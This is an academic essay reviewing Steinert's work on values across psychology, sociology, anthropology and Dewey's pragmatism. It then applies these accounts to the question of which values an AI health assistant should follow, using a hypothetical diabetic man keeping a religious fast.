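Self-selection is a less likely explanation when circumstances change for a whole country. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, argued that people's values depend on how secure their survival is. As living standards rise, people move from "materialist" values, which centre on survival, to "postmaterialist" ones such as self-expression, gender equality and protecting the environment. These changes can then affect politics. Steinert cites several studies in support, including one of Japanese newspaper editorials from 1945 to 2000, which found that values changed in phases of economic development.

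Values may adapt to a political regime without changing again soon after it ends. In *Influences of adaptation to communist rule on value priorities in Eastern Europe*, Schwartz and Bardi (1997) compared countries, expecting people who had adapted to communist rule to give more importance to conservatism and hierarchy, and less to equality and autonomy. The results largely supported this expectation. In *Value Adaptation to the Imposition and Collapse of Communist Regimes*, Schwartz, Bardi and Bianchi (2000) treated the regimes' rise and fall as a natural experiment. According to Steinert, they found no significant effect of the collapse on people's values even five to six years later.

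This is evidence against quick adaptation, but it is weaker evidence about Inglehart's theory. The end of communism brought political freedom, but many people also lost their jobs and savings, and Inglehart would not expect them to become postmaterialists. He also thought that people form their basic values when young, so most change comes as new generations replace old ones, which takes longer than five years.

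The global financial crisis is a more direct test. Steinert reports that Sortheix and colleagues (2019) found young Europeans moving away from values such as hedonism and towards security and tradition, as both Inglehart and Schwartz would predict. Findings on the speed of change are harder to fit into one account. In Turkey, Meral Çileli found that young people's values became more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995, whereas Schwartz, Bardi and Bianchi found little change over a period of about the same length. Steinert explains the Turkish result as adaptation to new economic conditions and adds that values don't always change so quickly. He is right, but if adaptation can take six years in one country and much longer in another, almost any survey result is compatible with it, so researchers need to say beforehand how fast they expect values to change and in which people.

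Researchers need to say what kind of value change they mean. Schwartz's survey tracks how people rank a fixed list of values. The anthropologist Joel Robbins also considers societies that take up new values, such as a group in Papua New Guinea that converted to Christianity. Marshall Sahlins described how people use old cultural categories to interpret new events, and how this changes what the categories mean. Survey answers would not show a change in meaning if, for example, a Czech woman rated freedom at 6 in both 1988 and 1995 but meant freedom to travel the first time and freedom from debt the second.

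### Dewey's value inquiry

Inglehart and Schwartz explain why people's values shift, whether or not they improve, while Dewey wanted to explain how people can revise their values for good reasons. He thought this happens when habits break down and people have to ask what they want and whether it is worth wanting, a process he called valuation. They test a new value judgment by acting on it and seeing whether it solves the problem, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis. Steinert calls this "value inquiry" and stresses that for pragmatists it never ends.

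Suppose a family has always cared for its elderly at home, but now every adult has a job. They first plan to keep the grandmother at home. When they work out what this would require, they see she would spend most days alone. They realize they mainly wanted her to be among people she knows, so they try a day centre where she has friends. If she is miserable there, they will have to think again.

Keeping her at home was an end-in-view, Dewey's term for a provisional aim that guides action. Steinert compares ends-in-view to the plans for a house, which guide the builders but are not the house. Dewey refused to treat means and ends separately because people understand an aim properly only when they look at the means, as the family did. He also held that any end can become a means to a further end, so there are no final ends.

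One objection is that people may disagree about whether a problem has been solved. The parents may be satisfied with the day centre while the grandmother hates it. Dewey could reply that her unhappiness is a reason to continue the inquiry. But this reply assumes that her unhappiness counts, and parents who cared only about their own convenience might consider the problem solved.

Steinert recommends refining Dewey's account with modernization theory, Inglehart's thesis about economic development. The two share the idea that values respond to circumstances, but a man who becomes more attached to tradition because he fears losing his job has not changed his values through inquiry. Dewey also distinguished the desired from the desirable, and a theory of how insecurity changes what people desire cannot show that the new desires are better. Steinert also passes over a disagreement between Dewey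 and the sociologists Weber and Parsons, who both explained action by ultimate ends. Dewey said such ends do not exist.

### How far the comparisons get

Steinert is most useful when he shows that a shared word covers different ideas. His discussion of "hierarchy", for example, will keep a psychologist from mistaking Dumont's ranking for a list of priorities. Elsewhere he is often too quick to count a similarity as common ground.

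The idea that values are responses to problems a group has to solve appears in four of the six comparisons and is the closest thing in the chapter to a common theory. However, the problems are of two kinds. The anthropologists Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck meant questions that every society faces, such as whether people should submit to nature, live in harmony with it or dominate it. Schwartz's theory likewise starts from permanent human needs. Dewey and the sociologist Pat Hutcheon meant new problems, which old ways of thinking cannot solve. Permanent problems may explain why every society has values, but only new ones can explain why a society's values change. An integrated theory would have to connect the two, which Steinert does not attempt.

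Steinert hopes that a common vocabulary will lead to an interdisciplinary theory of values. It would prevent some misunderstandings, but Weber and Dumont would still disagree about whether a paramount value orders the domains of society. In many of his other suggestions, Steinert says only that it "could be worthwhile" for one discipline to look at another, without naming a question that the two could answer together. The chapter is still a very good reading list for someone starting a joint project.

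The published text also has some factual slips. Steinert says that Windelband is considered the father of modern psychology, a title that usually goes to Wilhelm Wundt. He gives hedonism the goal of stimulation and lists Rokeach, a social psychologist, among the anthropologists. He says Allport and Vernon's 1931 work drew on a suggestion by Adler, citing Franz Adler's 1956 article on sociology, but his own psychology chapter names their actual source, Eduard Spranger. He also calls the political philosopher Michael Walzer "Martin." None of these mistakes affects his argument. His summary of the study of recruits, students and migrants is more serious, because it makes the evidence that people adapt their values look stronger than it is.

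## Which values a technology or an AI system should follow

Steinert does not address this question in the book. He comes closest on the last page, where he criticizes psychologists for locating values inside individuals and neglecting culture, and writes that values are "related to practices, rituals, and even artifacts". He says nothing more about the artifacts.

In other publications on technology, Steinert and his colleagues at Delft start from the premise that technology is not neutral. *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, a chapter he co-wrote, states that design choices imply value choices. A car designer, for example, has to decide how much protection to give pedestrians.

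### How a technology can have values

It is fairly clear what it means for a person to have values, but less clear for a dam or an algorithm. Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, describes two accounts. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes think that an artifact embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and the properties they gave it help to realize that value. Michael Klenk looks instead at affordances, the actions that an artifact makes possible or likely for its users.

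Suppose a company builds a health assistant to protect people's health, but anxious users stay up all night asking it about their symptoms. On Van de Poel and Kroes's account, health is a value the designers intended but the assistant does not embody, at least for these users. On Klenk's account, the assistant may embody something nobody wanted, because it makes the all-night questioning likely. Klenk's account better describes unplanned harm, while Van de Poel and Kroes's is more useful for checking whether a company has done what it set out to do.

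Johnson and Verdicchio criticize the idea of "embedding" values, as if values were fixed things that a designer could insert into an artifact. Steinert keeps the idea but agrees that values are not fixed at the design stage. He thinks embedded values last only as long as people maintain the technology, the rules for using it and the habits of those involved.

Steinert also says that people embody values, because they endorse them and act on them. This stretches "embody" to cover both being designed to serve a value, as a safety device is, and caring about it, as an engineer does. Steinert lists three definitions of people's values: Kluckhohn's conceptions of the desirable, Schwartz's abstract goals, and the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's stable patterns of emotion and desire. He doesn't choose between them, since people hold values on any of these definitions. That is enough for his argument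 about maintenance, but a designer who has promised to follow people's values needs to know which of these to look for.

### A fast that harms the person keeping it

The following hypothetical example does not come from Steinert or his colleagues. A man with diabetes is keeping a religious fast. He has nearly fainted twice, and he asks an AI health assistant to help him get through the remaining ten days. The company running it has promised that the assistant will follow its users' values.

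If the man's values are whatever he wants at the moment, the assistant should help him, perhaps by suggesting what to eat before dawn and when to rest.

A psychologist would ask what he cares about in many situations, not only this one. Suppose he fills in Schwartz's survey and rates tradition at 7 and security at 5. The assistant can infer that tradition generally matters more to him than security, but not how much danger he would accept to fast for ten days, since someone who has always put tradition first may still not want to die for it.

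An assistant that followed his community's norms might give the opposite advice. If his religion excuses the sick, it would advise him to eat. But a community's norms can conflict. The official rule may excuse him while his relatives admire people who carry on regardless, and the assistant would have to choose between them. Steinert and his co-authors worry more generally about machines that follow norms. According to an abstract in *S. Steinert*, TU Delft's list of his publications, many researchers seem to assume that norms represent good behaviour that robots should learn, and the paper presents seven problems with this view.

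An anthropologist would ask what the fast means to the people who keep it. In one community, going hungry may be a way of sharing the condition of the poor, and the assistant could suggest that the man feed a poor family instead. In another, the fast may be an act of obedience, and choosing his own substitute would defeat its purpose. The man may also be influenced by what Joel Robbins calls an exemplar, a person or cultural form that realizes a value as fully as the culture allows. Steinert recommends this concept to psychologists. If everyone in the man's family reveres a grandfather who fasted through his last illness, he may feel that eating is a failure even if the rules permit it.

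Finally, the assistant could aim at what is in fact good for him. A doctor can tell him what fasting does to his blood sugar, but not how much his faith contributes to his life. According to Tiberius's theory of well-being, a person does well by fulfilling his values, which can support or hinder each other. If this fast ruins his health, he will find it harder to look after his children and attend worship, so it may frustrate much of what he values, including his religion. An objectivist could add that losing his health is bad for him whether or not he values it.

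If his religion exempts the sick from fasting, the assistant can start by telling him about the danger and the exemption, and he may well change his mind. The case is harder if his religion makes no exception. Then his wish, his ranking of values and his community's norms may all favour the fast while his health gets worse, and the company's promise to follow his values doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

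Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for AI in general: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He considers the differences significant. The first two are easy to confuse in the man's request, because he asked for help to finish the fast but probably meant help to finish it without collapsing. Values are only one item on Gabriel's list, and Steinert's book is useful here because it explains how many different things "values" could mean.

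### Why preferences are not enough

Engineers have a practical reason to like revealed preferences, the preferences people show in their behaviour, because a system can infer them from data without asking anyone about religion. But suppose the man eats at three o'clock on most afternoons. A system that learned from this would rank eating above fasting for him, and might start sending him lunch recipes. He is ashamed of these lapses. They show what he desires, which, as Kluckhohn pointed out, may differ from what he finds desirable.

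Ideal preferences are what the man would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly. Following them corrects for simple mistakes, such as not knowing that the sick are exempt from fasting. They are less helpful when people disagree about religion itself. An atheist may think that a fully informed person would not fast, while a believer may think that such a person would fast more strictly. To work out the man's ideal preferences, the designers would have to decide who is right or that the assistant should leave his religious beliefs alone. They cannot derive either decision from his preferences.

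*Moral machines*, a chapter in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises the more basic objection that preferences and utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes, have no intrinsic ethical significance, however convenient they are for computation. This is plausible, because a system that satisfied somebody's preference for humiliating his neighbour would not thereby do any good.

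The chapter instead suggests aiming, in the long term, for machines with something like virtue or moral character. Steinert's distinction between values and virtues helps explain the difference, since people usually apply value words such as "unjust" to objects and states of affairs, and virtue words such as "loyal" to people and their actions. So a designer who follows the chapter would ask how a kind and honest adviser would treat the fasting man, rather than which outcome scores highest. Such an adviser would not trick him into eating, but two kind and honest advisers could still disagree about whether to help him finish the fast.

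A defender of preferences might answer that following the man's preferences at least leaves the decision to him. This is a strong reason to take his preferences seriously, perhaps the strongest. But it relies on the value of letting people run their own lives, so it does not show that values are nothing more than preferences.

### Measuring the values of a language model

The word "values" is just as ambiguous when researchers apply it to an AI system. They could give a language model Schwartz's questionnaire, which would yield ratings of abstract goals. They could also record which values appear in the advice it gives in conversations, which would show the standards it applies in particular cases. The results might differ, since a model could rate tradition low and still give advice that follows religious custom whenever a user mentions it.

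Neither method would show whether the model's advice to the fasting man was good. Researchers would also have to avoid the circularity that Spates found in sociology. If they inferred a model's benevolence only from its kind replies, they could not then use that benevolence to explain those replies.

### From what people value to what a system ought to do

Even if we measured people's values perfectly, we would not know from that alone which values an AI system should follow. If a survey found that nine out of ten people in a country think wives should obey their husbands, it would not follow that an AI system there ought to encourage wives to obey.

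In *Value Change and Technological Design*, the Delft researchers Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) distinguish the values people hold, which psychologists and sociologists describe, from the values that moral reasons support. They recommend that designers focus on the second kind, while also considering what the people affected think about moral values. Van de Poel's article *Understanding value change* likewise treats normative accounts of value change as relatively independent of descriptive ones.

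Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, explain why designers who want to follow the moral reasons should still consider what people value. They distinguish whether people accept a technology from whether it is ethically acceptable, but they think people's emotions can help answer the second question too. Emotions are a "gateway" to values, but they can be mistaken. For instance, fear is unfitting if its object is perfectly safe.

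Steinert and Roeser warn against dismissing an emotion too quickly. An engineer who looks only at accident figures may call the neighbours' fear of a chemical plant irrational, when they are troubled that a poor district has to bear all the risk. They also distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is socially appropriate. A joke can be funny even where it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, the fasting man's guilt about eating may be unfitting if his religion excuses him from the fast, even when his family expects him to feel guilty. The assistant can still learn from his guilt how much the fast matters to him.

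One difficulty with using emotions as evidence in this way is that the assistant can't know whether the man's guilt is fitting unless it already knows whether he did anything wrong, which the guilt was supposed to help it find out. Steinert and Roeser's view is more modest than this objection assumes. They need emotions only to draw attention to considerations that designers may have missed, and somebody still has to assess those considerations.

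Even a designer with a complete and correct theory of value would still need an account of what the assistant may do to promote what is good, because "good" is an evaluative word and "ought" a deontic one. In the book's philosophy chapter, Steinert notes that questions of right and wrong concern what people owe to one another. Even if everybody agrees that it would be better for the man to eat, it does not follow that the assistant should refuse to answer his questions, still less lie to him about the time of sunset. What it should do also depends on what the company promised him and on his right to make his own decisions.

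### When values change

Another objection is that a system built around today's values will serve people badly when those values change. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe five ways this can happen.

| Kind of change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health became relevant to wind turbines when studies linked their noise to health problems |
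| Priorities change | Car designers gave more weight to the safety of people outside the car |
| A value changes its meaning | Many people now understand privacy as control over data, where they once thought of a room of their own |
| Designers have to specify a value differently | The European Union outlawed battery cages, so housing for hens had to meet new requirements |

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies. Designers can make a technology adaptable, as with software whose settings users can change. They can let people use it in different ways, as with a thermostat that also has a manual control. Or they can make it "value robust", so that it works acceptably even if people later rank or interpret the relevant values differently.

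The third strategy needs more work. The researchers say that a robust design should be "good enough" under different sets of values, but also that designers should pick the option with the best average score. These criteria can conflict. Suppose one design scores 9, 9 and 1 out of 10 under three sets of values, and another scores 6 each time. The first has the higher average, but only the second is good enough under all three. Averaging also assumes that designers can measure success under different sets of values on one scale, which is doubtful if the values are incommensurable.

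Designers don't have to foresee everything, because people can also change a technology after its release. Steinert gives the example of engineers replacing the parts of an algorithm that produce biased results and keeping the rest. Sometimes people change a norm to preserve a value, as many educational organizations did when ChatGPT appeared and they revised their rules to protect scientific integrity.

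AI systems add a complication because they can change without anyone deciding to change them. van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, points out that a system that learns from its surroundings may lose the values its designers gave it. He proposes that designers impose "meta-values" on how the system develops, including reversibility, transparency and accountability. (These are not Lambek's meta-values.) The system might, for example, store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can go back to one. He doesn't want to build moral reasoning into the machine to solve the problem, partly because more complex systems tend to produce more surprises.

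The meta-values would be hard constraints that the system could not unlearn. Van de Poel leaves more substantive values, such as fairness and avoiding harm, open to revision, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. This answers the objection that any fixed values will become outdated, provided the meta-values last. Reversibility probably will last, but accountability is less certain to, since people may come to disagree about whether a health assistant should answer to its users, its owners or the state.

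Van de Poel also wants to leave people room to use a system in ways its designers did not intend, partly because users may have different priorities. He makes exceptions, such as for chain saws that run only when held with both hands, where he thinks the added safety is worth the lost freedom. The fasting man is a harder case because, although he too is mainly a danger to himself, an assistant that refused to help him would be interfering with his religion. That matters more to him than being able to saw with one hand matters to a chain saw user.

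Being able to restore an earlier version helps when the system has changed for the worse, but not when society has changed and the system hasn't, because the earlier version would be even more out of date. In that case, the operators have to adapt the system and decide which changes in people's values it should follow. If extreme fasting became fashionable, an assistant that simply adapted to its users would start to encourage it.

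Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference. They think moral values can change because people learn new facts, have new experiences or face new moral problems. When Google tested Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, people felt it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording. That experience was a reason to think privacy involves more than control over information. A fashion for fasting would give the assistant's operators no comparable reason to care less about their users' health.
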